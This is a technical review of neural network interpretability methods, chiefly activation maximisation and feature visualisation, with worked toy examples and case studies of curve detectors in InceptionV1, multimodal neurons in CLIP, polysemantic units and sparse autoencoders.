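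The derivative itself involves no such choice, and the two kinds of result are not competing estimates of a single quantity called importance. Sarpong and Commey similarly argue that each method for dividing a prediction among its inputs defines importance through assumptions about baselines, paths or absent features, and that authors should report those assumptions with the result. They cite a comparison by Krishna and colleagues of six methods on four tasks, in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. Their survey covers work from 2024 or earlier, plus one paper from 2025, so it organises older results and does not test whether the methods disagree as much on newer networks.

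They also warn against reading any of these results as causal claims about the world. The wine model's curve shows what the model predicts for a different pH input. Whether adjusting the pH in the barrel would improve the wine depends on chemistry that the model may not capture.

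## Activation maximisation: finding the input a unit responds to most

A saliency map uses the gradient once, at a chosen image, while activation maximisation uses it repeatedly to change the image. It changes the image slightly in the direction that raises a unit's activation, recomputes the gradient, and repeats until the activation stops rising. The final image is called a feature visualisation, and people interpret it as a picture of what the unit responds to.

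### The objective and the search

Erhan, Bengio and colleagues (2009), in *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network*, introduced the method. They keep the network's weights θ fixed and look for

x* = argmax h_ij(θ, x), over all x with ‖x‖ = ρ

Here h_ij is the activation of unit i in layer j, and argmax stands for the input that gives the largest value. The norm ‖x‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared pixel values.

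Without the norm constraint, there may be no input that maximises the activation. If a unit only adds up weighted pixels, doubling every pixel value doubles the sum, so the activation has no upper limit. With the norm fixed at ρ, the best input for such a unit is a scaled copy of its weights, so for the first layer the method gives no more information than displaying the weights. It becomes useful in deeper layers, where the weights apply to the outputs of other units instead of pixels.

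No simple formula gives x* for those layers, so Erhan and colleagues search for it by gradient ascent. They start from random pixel values and repeat the update

x ← x + η ∂h_ij/∂x

where η is the step size. After each step they rescale x to the average norm of the images in the dataset.

Gradient ascent can stop at a local maximum, an input that activates the unit more than similar inputs do but less than some other input would. Erhan and colleagues therefore ran nine searches from different random starts. Their networks had learned from handwritten digits or from 12-by-12-pixel patches of photographs. Even for units in the third layer, most starts led to roughly the same pattern, and the patterns mostly activated the units they came from and not the others. But with 20-by-20-pixel patches, the searches no longer led to a single pattern. Erhan and colleagues suspected that larger images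 were too varied. Later networks take images of more than 200 pixels a side, so there is little reason to expect searches on them to lead to a single pattern.

### Two searches on the toy network

The unit h2 = max(0, x2 − x1) is simple enough to follow by hand. Its gradient is (−1, 1) where x2 exceeds x1. The search starts from (0.3, 0.5), uses a step size of 0.1, clips both inputs to between 0 and 1, and goes as follows.

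| Step | Input | h2 |
|---|---|---|
| Start | (0.3, 0.5) | 0.2 |
| 1 | (0.2, 0.6) | 0.4 |
| 2 | (0.1, 0.7) | 0.6 |
| 3 | (0, 0.8) | 0.8 |
| 4 | (0, 0.9) | 0.9 |
| 5 | (0, 1) | 1.0 |

At step 4 the update gives (−0.1, 0.9), and clipping moves x1 back to 0. After step 5 the input stays at (0, 1), which is the maximum.

At (0.6, 0.2), h2 outputs zero and its gradient is also zero, so a search that starts there never moves. Someone who tried only this starting point might conclude that h2 responds to no input.

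Erhan and colleagues avoid this problem by defining the activation as the sum that enters the unit's non-linear function. For h2 that sum is x2 − x1, whose gradient is (−1, 1) everywhere. The search from (0.6, 0.2) then reaches (0.3, 0.5) after three steps and (0, 1) after eight. In a deep network, zeros in the layers below can still block the gradient.

The constraint affects the answer too. If the norm has to be 1 and the inputs may leave the square, the sum x2 − x1 is largest at about (−0.71, 0.71), where it equals 1.41. In an image, the negative value would be a pixel darker than black. Erhan and colleagues allowed such values. When they forced the pixels of their digit images into the range from 0 to 1, the results got worse.

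### Choosing what to maximise

The same search works for any number that the network computes from the image. *Feature Visualization* (Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert, 2017) lists the usual choices. Maximising a single neuron, which in a convolutional layer means one channel at one position, produces a pattern only in the part of the image that the position covers. Maximising a whole channel, summed over all positions, tends to fill the image with copies of the pattern. Maximising the sum of the squares of all the activations in a layer strengthens whatever the layer already responds to in the image.

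Activation maximisation can also target a direction, which is a weighted sum of several units in one layer. The network's useful distinctions may not line up with single units, and a direction can capture patterns spread over many of them. Olah and colleagues found that random directions often produced interpretable images, though less often than single units did. They said they had almost no idea how to pick meaningful directions.

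For an output class, the choice is between the score S_c and the probability that the last step of the network, the softmax, computes from all the scores:

P_c = exp(S_c) / Σ exp(S_k), summed over all classes k

Simonyan and colleagues maximise a class's score rather than its softmax probability, because the probability can also rise when the scores of other classes fall. For example, if two classes both have a score of 5, each has a probability of 0.5. An image that keeps the first score at 5 but lowers the second to 0 raises the first class's probability to 0.993, although it contains no more evidence for that class. When Simonyan and colleagues tried maximising the probability, the class was harder to make out in the images. Olah and colleagues also got better images from scores, but they mention that this may be because gradient ascent works badly through the softmax.

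### Why the plain search produces noise

On photographs, the unconstrained search usually fails. It reaches a very high activation, but the image is mostly speckle and fine stripes. These are high-frequency patterns, meaning brightness changes sharply from one pixel to the next, whereas smooth shading is low-frequency.

Part of the reason is the number of pixels. The network that Yosinski, Clune and colleagues (2015) studied in *Understanding Neural Networks Through Deep Visualization* takes images of 227 by 227 pixels in three colours, or 154,587 input values. If the activation's slope with respect to every input value were only 0.001 per grey level and stayed constant, changing each value by one level in the favourable direction would raise the activation by about 155, and nobody would see the difference in the image. Adversarial examples, which are images with tiny alterations that make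 a network misclassify them, work the same way.

There are two proposed explanations for why the changes are of high frequency. Yosinski and colleagues tentatively attribute this to differences in activation between first-layer channels, many of which respond to edges. Over a large set of photographs, the five channels for the coarsest edges had an average activation of 90, and the five for the finest edges had 5.4. For fine detail to have a comparable effect on the next layer, that layer probably needs larger weights on the fine-edge channels. The backward pass multiplies by the same weights, so the gradient at the pixels contains too much fine detail. Olah and colleagues instead point to layers that skip positions or merge neighbouring ones to make their maps smaller, because each such layer leaves a checkerboard pattern in the gradient. Both effects could be present at once, and neither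 group claims to have settled the question.

### Penalties, blurring and clipping

A regulariser keeps the search away from such images. Simonyan and colleagues used a simple one, a penalty on the squared norm:

I* = argmax S_c(I) − λ‖I‖²

λ sets the weight of the penalty. Their network took images with the average training image subtracted, so an input with a norm of zero represents the average image, and the penalty pulls every pixel towards it. They started the search from that zero input and added the average back at the end. The results were among the first recognisable class images from a large convolutional network, and often showed several views or parts of the object scattered over one picture.

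In the toy network, a large enough penalty changes the answer. Maximising h2 − λ(x1² + x2²) over the square still gives (0, 1) for any λ up to 0.5, but λ = 1 gives (0, 0.5). The unit still responds most at (0, 1), so the shift comes entirely from the penalty.

A squared norm discourages extreme pixel values but not speckle as such, since shuffling the pixels of a smooth image leaves its norm unchanged. Yosinski and colleagues therefore added regularisers that take account of where pixels are and what they do. Instead of subtracting a penalty, they modify the image after each step:

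x ← r(x + η ∂a_i/∂x)

where a_i is the activation of unit i and r is an operation that makes the image slightly more regular. This form is more flexible, because r need not correspond to any penalty. They tried four operations:

- Decay multiplies every value by a number slightly below 1, which has much the same effect as the squared-norm penalty.
- Blurring averages each pixel with its neighbours and so weakens high frequencies. To save time, they applied it only every few steps.
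- The first kind of clipping sets pixels with small values to zero, which leaves parts of the image blank when the unit does not need them.
- The second kind sets pixels to zero if they contribute little to the activation. Measuring each contribution exactly would take one run of the network per pixel, so they estimated it by multiplying the pixel's values by their slopes and adding up the three colours.

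They tried 300 random combinations of settings and kept four that complemented each other. One of the four gives mostly coarse shapes, another fine texture, and a third isolated outlines. They judged the images by eye, which is a reasonable way to find images people can read but doesn't select for images that faithfully show what a unit responds to.

Blurring weakens real edges along with the noise, because sharp edges consist partly of high frequencies. A unit that responds to fine texture may therefore appear to respond to something softer.

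### Random shifts and a different set of coordinates

Olah and colleagues combined two other remedies. The first is to transform the image at random before each step, so that the search maximises an average:

x* = argmax E[a(τ(x))], where τ is a random transformation

One method shifts the image by up to 16 pixels, changes its size by up to 5%, rotates it by up to 5 degrees, and shifts it again by up to 8 pixels. Speckle that raises the activation only when each dot falls on a particular pixel produces a low activation on average across these changes, whereas a shape such as an eye still works after a small shift. The prior is that whatever the unit really responds to will still activate it after small movements, which is plausible for photographs but would be wrong for a unit that depends on exact position.

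Their second remedy changes the coordinates in which the search takes its steps. A Fourier transform rewrites an image as a sum of waves, each with a frequency, a magnitude (how strong the wave is) and a phase (where its crests lie). Olah and colleagues let the search adjust a set of Fourier coefficients z and obtain the image from them:

x = F⁻¹(w ⊙ z)

F⁻¹ turns waves back into pixels, and w multiplies each frequency by a fixed number, large for low frequencies and small for high ones, as in natural photographs. If the gradient for one frequency of the image is g, the gradient for its coefficient is wg by the chain rule. A step of ηwg in the coefficient changes that frequency in the image by ηw²g. For the same g, a frequency whose w is a tenth as large therefore changes a hundredth as fast. The method also separates the colours in a similar way, since red, green and blue values tend to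 rise and fall together in photographs.

The new coordinates leave every image reachable and the maxima in the same places, but the search reaches smooth images long before noisy ones. Olah and colleagues could not tell whether the coordinates only speed up the search or steer it to different maxima. Their searches had not converged after 2,560 steps, and more steps kept raising the activation. When the number of steps affects the picture, it is also part of the prior, and authors should report it.

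### Searching through an image generator

Nguyen, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2016), in *Synthesizing the preferred inputs for neurons in neural networks*, went much further in restricting the search. They used a second network, a generator G, which takes a list of numbers called a code and returns an image. Its makers had trained it to rebuild photographs from the activations they produce in one layer of a classifier, and to do so realistically enough that a third network could not tell the results from real photographs. The search changes only the code y:

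y* = argmax a(G(y)) − λ‖y‖

The gradient runs backwards from the unit through the classifier to the image, then through the generator to the code. Both networks stay fixed. Nguyen and colleagues also clipped each number in the code to a range typical of real photographs, which improved the images a lot. The search can return only images that the generator can produce, and those look almost real.

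A photograph of a lawn mower usually contains grass, so a unit's strong response to the photograph does not reveal whether the unit depends on the grass. Nguyen and colleagues argue that we can be more confident that it does if a synthetic image for the lawn-mower unit contains grass. That inference works for a search with a weak prior, but a generator that has learned from photographs of mowers on lawns might add the grass by itself. Nguyen and colleagues maintain that the overall structure in their images does not come from the generator, and they found no sign that it copied its training images. But they also found that the images got worse as the inspected network's architecture became less like the one from which the generator had learned, and that faces came out badly for hidden units. Differences between two networks' images may therefore come from how well the generator suits each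 network.

### Fixing the magnitudes

Fel, Boissin and colleagues (2023), in *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization*, wanted readable images from large networks without a generator. They had noticed that the Fourier method, when applied to a vision transformer, produced images with far more energy in the high frequencies than photographs have, which did not happen with older networks. Their method, MACO, splits each Fourier coefficient into its magnitude r and its phase φ, fixes every magnitude at its average over a large set of photographs, and searches over the phases only:

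φ* = argmax E[a(τ(F⁻¹(r e^{iφ})))]

High-frequency noise can no longer build up, because the magnitude of each frequency is fixed. The magnitudes also determine the norm of the image, so fixing them is a much stricter version of the 2009 constraint ‖x‖ = ρ, with a separate limit for every frequency. The method leaves the phases free because experiments in psychology found that people recognise objects mainly by phase. It has half as many numbers to adjust, no λ to choose and only two random transformations (cropping and added noise), so there are fewer settings to tune by eye.

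MACO also produces a transparency map. It averages each pixel's gradient over all the steps of the search, much as SmoothGrad averages gradients over noisy copies of an input, and fades out the areas where the average is small.

MACO uses no learned image model, as Fel and colleagues say, but its average magnitudes are still a prior. They acknowledge that if a network depends on a spurious feature, displaying that feature may require an image whose magnitudes differ from those of photographs. For example, a unit that responds to a fine regular grid needs an image with far more energy at one frequency than MACO allows.

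### Matching real images instead of maximising

Görgün, Schiele and Fischer (2025), in *VITAL*, gave up the maximum altogether. They argue that repeated patterns and odd colours appear in feature visualisations precisely because these drive activations far above their normal level. VITAL instead looks for an image whose activations are distributed like those of real images:

1. Choose reference images. For a class, these are random photographs of that class. For a hidden unit, they are the patches of training photographs that activate it most.
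2. Run the references through the network and record, for each channel in a few layers, all the values in its map. Sort the values, and average the sorted lists over the references.
3. Do the same for the image under construction, and compute the mean squared difference between the two sorted lists.
4. Change the image by gradient descent to reduce this difference, together with small penalties on the norm and on differences between neighbouring pixels.

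A map with four positions illustrates why this discourages repetition. Suppose the reference values are 0, 1, 6 and 1, because the pattern occurs once. An image full of copies might give 5, 5, 0 and 5. The sorted lists are 0, 1, 1, 6 and 0, 5, 5, 5, and their mean squared difference is 8.25. Values of 1, 6, 0 and 1 would reduce it to zero, because sorting removes the effect of the pattern's position.

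For hidden units, Görgün and colleagues also multiply each activation by a relevance score, which estimates how much that activation contributes to the unit, and match the products. They do this because a channel that responds to grass will be active in most photographs of birds, even if the unit under study responds only to beaks. The score comes from a separate explanation method, so any fault in that method carries over to the picture.

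In the VITAL paper's tests, ResNet50 assigned 99.9% of VITAL's class images to the intended class, compared with 29.4% of MACO's and 21.3% of the Fourier method's. A separate network that matches images with descriptions classified 66.6% of VITAL's images correctly, compared with 12.9% of MACO's and 69.1% of real photographs. People also found VITAL's images easier to understand. But MACO's results seem to depend a good deal on the set-up. Fel and colleagues had earlier tested MACO images made for a related network, ResNetV2, on six other classifiers, which put between 82% and 97% of the images in the right class.

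It is less clear that VITAL's pictures show what a unit responds to. In the basic version for classes, the loss compares activations in the layers below the class unit and does not use the unit's own weights, so replacing those weights would not change the picture if the reference photographs stayed the same. The picture shows what the earlier layers retain from photographs of the class. Erhan and colleagues wanted to find the input that activates a unit most, which is a different question. The version for hidden units is more informative because its relevance scores depend on the unit.

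### What the prior adds

Olah and colleagues arrange the methods along a spectrum, from search with no regulariser to picking real photographs from a dataset. Methods closer to the dataset end give images that are easier to read, but more of the content comes from the prior and less from the unit.

Fel and colleagues measured one part of this trade-off by removing the components of MACO one after another, for class units in a vision transformer. A lower distance in their results means the image is more like photographs of the class.

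| Version | Class score | Distance from real images |
|---|---|---|
| Full MACO | 5.12 | 572 |
| Without the transparency map | 5.05 | 618 |
| Also without cropping | 8.18 | 680 |
| Also without noise | 11.7 | 707 |
| Fourier method | 3.22 | 673 |
| Fourier method without random transformations | 12.4 | 736 |

Removing the random transformations more than doubled the class score under MACO and almost quadrupled it under the Fourier method, but made the images less natural in both cases. Full MACO achieves a higher score and more natural images than the Fourier method, so a well-chosen prior can improve both. Still, the most readable images fall far short of maximum activation. Nguyen and colleagues found no correlation between how strongly an image activated a unit and how recognisable it was.

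The fact that an image is readable is therefore weak evidence that it faithfully shows what the unit responds to. Varying the prior and looking for what stays the same can help. Yosinski and colleagues recommend viewing the results of all four of their settings together. A shape that appears under blurring, clipping and random shifts is less likely to be a product of any one of them. This check doesn't help if all the priors share a bias, and nearly all of them favour images that resemble photographs.

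### Units with several preferred patterns

Even a perfect search returns only one input, but a unit may respond equally strongly to several. For example, a unit that returns |x1 − x2| has two maxima on the square, (0, 1) and (1, 0). A search from (0.3, 0.5) ends at the first and a search from (0.6, 0.2) ends at the second, and neither reveals the other maximum.

For cases like this, Erhan and colleagues suggested averaging the results, keeping the one with the highest activation, or displaying them all. Averaging is risky because the average of (0, 1) and (1, 0) is (0.5, 0.5), where this unit returns zero. Keeping only the best result hides the second pattern, so displaying them all is safest, provided the random starts reach every maximum.

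Olah and colleagues make the search produce several different images on purpose. They build a group of images at once and add a diversity term to the objective. For each image they compute a table G of how strongly each pair of channels is active at the same positions:

G_ij = Σ (activation of channel i × activation of channel j), summed over all positions

This table describes the textures in an image regardless of where they are. The diversity term is minus the sum of the similarities between each pair of images' tables, so the objective rises when the images differ in texture. In their examples, the extra images corrected several first impressions and showed that some units respond to quite unrelated things. But rewarding difference can also introduce details that have nothing to do with the unit, such as stray eyes. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune instead start the searches from real images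 of different kinds.

A single optimum also does not show which input changes leave the unit's output the same. Adding the same amount to both inputs of h2, for example, does not change its output, which is 0.2 at both (0.3, 0.5) and (0.7, 0.9). This cannot be inferred from the optimum at (0, 1) alone. *Visualization of optimal stimuli and invariances*, a page from Stanford, shows such directions next to the optimum for this reason.

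### Synthetic images and the strongest natural examples

An alternative to optimising an input is to run a dataset through the network and keep the images that activate the unit most. This needs no gradient, regulariser or step size, and the images are certain to be realistic. It also shows the unit's moderate and weak responses, which maximisation leaves out.

Erhan and colleagues considered this first and saw two difficulties: deciding how many images to keep, and working out what they have in common, which may be only a small part of each. The lawn mower on its grass is an example. Olah and colleagues think the main advantage of synthetic images is that they separate what causes a response from what merely accompanies it, though this holds only to the extent that the prior is weak.

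A dataset can also lack the relevant images. If x1 equals x2 in all the data, h2 returns zero for every example, so a search through the data finds nothing, whereas gradient ascent finds (0, 1). This result matters to someone who worries about unusual inputs, but someone who only wants to know how the network behaves on data like these can ignore h2.

For large networks, the gap between synthetic and natural images is wide. Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024), in *Don't trust your eyes*, report that synthetic images usually activate units far more than any natural image does, and that networks process the two kinds largely along different paths. It is safer to use both, as Yosinski and colleagues did in a tool that displays them side by side. The comparison is most informative when the two disagree. Agreement is weaker evidence with VITAL, because its pictures of hidden units start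 from the natural patches that activate those units most, and so can hardly differ from them.

### Vision transformers

A vision transformer cuts an image into square patches and represents each patch as a list of numbers, called a token. Its layers repeatedly update the tokens using attention, an operation that mixes information from all over the image. The class scores still have gradients with respect to the pixels, so the search for an input that maximises a score needs no change.

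Vision transformers have no convolutional channels, so the unit has to be chosen differently. Zhu and Cangelosi (2025), in *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization*, treat one position in each token's list of numbers as a channel and combine its values over all the tokens. They run the same Fourier search with random transformations, for 1,000 steps, on three convolutional networks and one vision transformer. The method produced images for all four networks, including their hidden layers. The images for the transformer's classes were more diffuse, with less clear outlines, which Zhu and Cangelosi attribute to attention. They compared the images by eye, and the search method could be responsible for some of the difference, given what Fel and colleagues found about high frequencies in transformers.

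Other work from 2025 uses natural examples and studies directions instead of single positions. A sparse autoencoder is an additional network that learns to express a layer's activations as a sum of a few directions, called features, from a large set. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) notes that features in early layers are often active in only a few patches, sometimes just one. It therefore displays the most active patches, since the whole image reveals little about these features.

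Han, Kim and Kwak (2025), in *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision*, point out that the patch where a feature is active may not be the one that activated it, because attention may already have brought in information from elsewhere. They use attribution methods to trace the feature's activation back to the pixels, which amounts to a sensitivity analysis of a hidden unit. The patches they found this way often differed from the most active ones, and had more effect on the feature when inserted into images. An activation map from a convolutional channel is easier to interpret, because each position covers a limited and known part of the image.

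### Text

Activation maximisation is harder to apply to language models because their inputs are discrete, so a word can't be changed slightly the way a pixel can be made slightly brighter. The model converts each word or piece of a word into a list of numbers, called its embedding, and gradient ascent can change those numbers. However, the result will normally lie between the embeddings of actual words. Suppose two words have the embeddings 0 and 1, and a unit returns max(0, 1 − 4|e − 0.5|) for an embedding e. The response peaks at e = 0.5, where the unit returns 1. The unit returns 0 for both words, so rounding to the nearest word loses the whole response.

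One can search over real words instead, but a vocabulary of 50,000 gives about 10^47 sequences of ten words, far too many to try them all, and the gradient is only a rough guide to the effect of replacing one word with another. The remedies for images do not carry over directly, since it makes no sense to blur a sentence or shift it by a few pixels. A prior for text would have to favour fluent sentences. A language model is the natural source of such a prior, but, as with image generators, part of the result may then come from the prior rather than from the unit.

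In practice, researchers mostly collect natural examples. A textbook chapter also called *Feature Visualization* describes units in a text model that respond at the end of a line or inside web addresses, using examples from the training data rather than from optimisation. "Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model" describes looking at the most strongly activating tokens as the usual way to interpret features in language models, and adapts the idea to images. For text, synthetic and natural examples are therefore rarely compared, and interpretations depend on what the chosen collection of text contains.

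## Case reports: what inspection has found in particular networks

Anyone can check a description of the toy unit h2 against its formula. Researchers have no such formula to hand for units in trained networks, so when they report that a unit responds to curves or to Spider-Man, they have to check the claim another way. Published case reports differ greatly in how much checking they include.

### Fish species in lakes

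Olden and Jackson (2002), in *Illuminating the "black box"*, trained a small network to predict the number of fish species in a lake from habitat measurements, and then inspected its weights. They multiplied the two weights along each path from an input through a hidden unit to the output, then added up the products for each input to get its overall connection weight. In the toy network, x1 has a product of 2 through h1 and −1 through h2, so its connection weight is 1. Both products for x2 are 1, so its connection weight is 2.

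A trained network has nonzero weights even if its data contained nothing to learn. Olden and Jackson therefore shuffled the species counts among the lakes, which breaks any link with the habitat, and retrained the network from the same starting weights. They repeated this many times and counted how often chance produced a weight as extreme as the real one. For example, if only nine of 999 shuffled networks match or exceed a weight, its p-value is 0.01.

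The shuffling makes it possible to discard connections that are no larger than chance would produce. Otherwise, a drawing of all the weights soon becomes unreadable. The blog post *Variable importance in neural networks* calls such diagrams "quite useless for anything but the simplest models". According to *Understanding the Mechanisms Modelled by Artificial Neural Networks*, the remaining connections show which inputs interact, because interacting inputs enter the same hidden unit with weights of opposite sign. The rule works for h2 but misses the interaction in h1, where both weights are positive but x2 has an effect only when 2x1 + x2 exceeds 1.

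Olden and Jackson also applied their test to an older score, Garson's algorithm, which ignores signs and adds up each input's share of the weights entering each hidden unit. On the toy network it gives x1 58% of the importance and x2 42%, the reverse of the ranking by connection weights. In *An accurate comparison of methods for quantifying variable importance in artificial neural networks* (2004), Olden, Joy and Death compared such methods on simulated data for which they knew the true ranking. Rankings by connection weight had an average similarity of 0.92 to the true ranking, against 0.28 to 0.74 for the other methods. Garson's algorithm came last, although ecologists used it most. The shuffling test could not have revealed this, because it only checks whether a score could be due to chance, not whether the score measures importance.

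### Dumbbells with arms

The best-known case from image networks rests on much less evidence. In *Inceptionism*, a post on Google's research blog, Mordvintsev, Olah and Tyka (2015) maximised the class scores of an image classifier, with a prior that neighbouring pixels should be correlated. The images for "dumbbell" contained dumbbells, but each had a muscular arm attached. They guessed that perhaps none of the training images showed a dumbbell without an arm holding it.

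The arms probably do reflect something in the network, because a prior about neighbouring pixels has no information about arms. But the post reports no test of the suggested cause. One could test it by counting the training photographs that include an arm, or by giving the network photographs of bare dumbbells and of arms holding nothing.

These tests could come out either way, because the images only show that an arm raises the dumbbell score. Suppose a dumbbell adds 3 to the score, an arm adds 1, and the network labels an image "dumbbell" whenever the score is above 2. Maximising the score would produce both objects, yet the network would label every bare dumbbell correctly and never label an arm alone as a dumbbell. So it is uncertain whether the images revealed a fault that affected any predictions. They did provide a specific hypothesis that would be easy to test, which is useful in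 itself.

### Curve detectors in InceptionV1

At the other extreme, ten units in layer 3b of InceptionV1, an image classifier from 2014, each appear to respond to curves in one orientation, with a radius of around 60 pixels. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) gives seven arguments for this, of which feature visualisation is only one. *Curve Detectors* (Cammarata, Goh and colleagues, 2020) describes many of the experiments in detail, mostly for a single unit, 3b:379.

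They began with natural images sampled at every level of activation. Images that strongly activated 3b:379 contained curves like the one in its feature visualisation. Weaker activations came from curves that were too flat or slightly rotated, and values around zero came mostly from straight lines. The most negative values, before the non-linear function sets them to zero, came from curves rotated by more than 45 degrees.

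Many of the images that most strongly activated unit 3b:379 were photographs of clocks, so the unit might have been a clock detector. To check, Cammarata and colleagues multiplied each activation in the layer below by its weight into the unit. These products plus a constant add up exactly to the unit's input. They then used feature visualisation to picture these contributions, which showed the curved edges in the photographs.

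Cammarata also sorted more than 800 images by hand, without seeing the unit's activations, into curves, imperfect curves, opposing curves and images with no curve. His labels matched the strong activations well, but at weaker activations the unit often responded to images in which he had found no curve. The pictures of contributions showed faint curves in many of these images, and the article suggests that 3b:379 may be better than a person at spotting them. This inference is the weakest step, because the layer below consists partly of line detectors and simpler curve detectors. A picture built from that layer's contributions is therefore likely to contain pieces of curves even when the unit has misfired.

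In one experiment, rotating a natural image made the response of one curve unit fade while that of the next rose, as it should if the units detect the same shape at different orientations. In another, drawings of curves with varying orientation and radius produced activations up to 24 standard deviations above the average for natural images. Colour and brightness hardly mattered. Angles activated the units less than curves did, but the effect grew as the corner became rounder. One weakness was that barely visible changes to a drawn curve could shift the activation by several standard deviations.

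The last three arguments concern the weights. Olah and colleagues found that each curve unit has positive weights from earlier curve detectors of similar orientation, arranged along the arc, and negative weights from those of opposing orientation. Units for circles and spirals in the next layer use the curve units' activations as expected. Finally, the group set all the weights of a small network by hand, following their account of the algorithm. *Curve Circuits* (2021) reports that this network's curve units respond to drawn curves approximately as the real ones do, over a range of radii and orientations.

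This much evidence, from methods that could easily have disagreed, rules out the idea that the curves in the feature visualisations are a by-product of the search. Olah and colleagues concede that some rare second kind of image might also activate the units.

### Detecting curves and missing curves

The word "detector" raises a further problem. Unit 3b:379 is active in only 11% of cases and strongly active in far fewer, so it responds weakly or not at all to most of the images that Cammarata would call curves. The article attributes this at least partly to labelling errors and the rarity of clear curves, and therefore omits the standard graph of how many curves the unit finds.

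The article weights each activation of unit 3b:379 by how often it occurs. An activation of 10 that occurs in 10% of cases counts as much as one of 500 that occurs in 0.2%, since both contribute 1 to the unit's average. On this measure, curves and imperfect curves account for 55% of that average. The article attributes the other 45% to labelling errors and misfires, which is possible, but that is a large share for errors to explain.

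Gale, Martin and colleagues (2020), in *Are there any ‘object detectors’ in the hidden layers of CNNs*, raised this kind of objection about a different network, AlexNet, and about whole objects. They compared several measures of how selective a unit is and found that the measures gave different answers. An invented example shows why. Suppose a dataset contains 1,000 photographs of buses, and the 100 images that activate a unit most are all buses. A threshold that admits only those 100 images makes no false detections, but it captures only 10% of the buses. If a lower threshold admits 800 buses and 5,000 other images, it captures 80% of the buses, but only 14% of the images it admits are buses.

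Gale and colleagues found such poor hit rates and high false-alarm rates even for units that an automatic labelling method had called object detectors. They concluded that networks of this type do not learn object detectors in their hidden layers. Their result does not contradict the one about curves, since edges and arcs are much simpler than buses. But it shows that a gallery of top images can hide such errors. For 3b:379, there is strong evidence that a curve is present when the unit is very active, but much weaker evidence that the unit is active whenever a curve is present.

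### Spider-Man and dollar signs in CLIP

Some units in CLIP, a network that OpenAI trained to match images with captions, respond to something more abstract than a shape. In *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, Goh, Olah and colleagues (2021) studied the units near the end of CLIP's image-processing half. Their best-known example responds to photographs of spiders, to Spider-Man in costume or in a drawing, and to an image of the written word "spider". They called such units multimodal, after neurons in the human brain. In 2005, neuroscientists had reported a neuron that fired for pictures of the actress Halle Berry, drawings of her and her written name, but not for other actors (Bau Lab, *Neuron Interpretation*).

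Goh and colleagues examined each unit using feature visualisation and the natural images that activated it most. For some units they also labelled images from across the range of activations, more than 1,500 in all. They compared the Spider-Man unit with one from InceptionV1 that responds to people's faces in photographs but hardly at all to drawn faces, so the methods do not find this abstraction everywhere.

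The most convincing check tested a prediction about the whole network. Unit 1330 responds to piggy banks and also to the string "$$$". If the network uses this unit to recognise piggy banks, then writing dollar signs on a picture of something else should cause an error. CLIP did classify a picture of a dog as a piggy bank when dollar signs were written on it. OpenAI reports that handwritten labels in ordinary photographs can also make the network misclassify what they show. Inspection thus revealed a fault that nobody had noticed in earlier systems. The attack does not quite prove that unit 1330 is responsible, because the dollar signs change the activations of many other units as well. Switching off the unit and repeating the attack would be a stricter test.

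Inspection also found associations that would be harmful in use. One unit connected the Middle East with terrorism, and another, unit 1257, was active both for dark-skinned people and for gorillas. The natural images are the important evidence here because they show that the associations exist, though not how much they affect CLIP's answers.

### Units that respond to unrelated things

Unit 4e:55 of InceptionV1 responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. Olah and colleagues argue that these share no subtle common property, because feature visualisation produces whiskers and eyes, furry legs, and shiny car bodywork as separate things. They call such units polysemantic, meaning they have several unrelated meanings.

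One cause they propose is superposition, in which a network spreads each feature over several units so that it can store more features than it has units. They found an apparent example in InceptionV1. One layer has a unit that detects cars from wheels at the bottom and windows at the top. The next layer spreads the information about cars over a number of units that mainly respond to dogs, and has no unit specifically for cars.

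A small example shows how this can work without losing anything. Take four units and assign one feature to each pair of them, which makes six features. When a feature is present, its two units return 1 and the others return 0. Let "car" be the feature assigned to units u1 and u2. A unit in the next layer can recover it exactly by computing

max(0, u1 + u2 − 1)

This is 1 for a car and 0 for each of the other five features on its own. The scheme fails when features occur together. If the feature of u1 and u3 appears alongside the feature of u2 and u4, all four units output 1 and the network detects a car that isn't there. This matters little for features that rarely appear in the same image, such as cars and dogs.

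Each unit in the example belongs to three features, so inspecting u1 alone will turn up three unrelated things, as with 4e:55. Activation maximisation may return any of the three or a mixture, and none of these is "the meaning" of u1. Connections are also harder to trace, because a single weight between two units with five meanings each stands for 25 possible relations.

The car can still be detected, however, along the direction u1 + u2, where a car scores 2 and every other single feature scores 1 or 0. This is why researchers began to inspect directions. Directions might also explain a gap in the CLIP work. OpenAI noticed that CLIP could often tell when a photograph came from San Francisco, but found no unit for San Francisco, and suspected that a direction or something more complicated carries the information.

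### From units to sparse features

Knowing that meaningful directions exist does not help much without a way to find them. With hundreds of units, there are far too many directions to try. Sparse autoencoders provide a list of candidates. They approximate the activations x of a layer as

x ≈ b + Σ f_i(x) d_i

where b is a constant, d_i is a direction and f_i(x) is how active that feature is. Training minimises the error of the approximation plus λ times a penalty on the sizes of the f_i, which pushes most of them to zero for any given input.

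Gorton (2024), in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, applied this method to the network where the problem had first come up. She trained sparse autoencoders on five early layers, with two to eight times as many features as units and 5 billion sampled activations for each. One unit that earlier researchers could not categorise contributed to several features, including a fairly clean detector of gradual changes in brightness.

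The description of the curve detectors also needed correcting. *Zoom In* claimed that they cover all 360 degrees, but the measurements in *Curve Detectors* showed two large gaps. Gorton repeated the test with drawn curves and found features that matched the known units, plus others that fill several of the gaps. The network detects curves at those angles through combinations of units that nobody had inspected. *Curve Detectors* was therefore right about each unit but gave an incomplete account of the layer.

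Gorton's results also show why the features need their own checks. One unit in layer 3b responds to curves in two very different orientations. The autoencoder split it into a left curve, a right curve and a leftover feature that still responded to both. Gorton suspected that the leftover was a failure of the method and trained two more autoencoders with a larger penalty weight, λ. The leftover feature shrank and the two single-curve features grew. That fits her suspicion, but a larger penalty also changes what counts as a good decomposition, so λ partly determines which features appear. It plays a similar role to the regulariser in activation maximisation, and the analyst now has a second trained model to check.

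Gorton still used feature visualisation to interpret the features, together with natural images sampled from ten levels of activation. While doing this, she discovered that her software library contained a slightly altered copy of InceptionV1 that behaved significantly differently from the original. Anyone who had produced images with that copy had been inspecting a different network from the one in the original reports.

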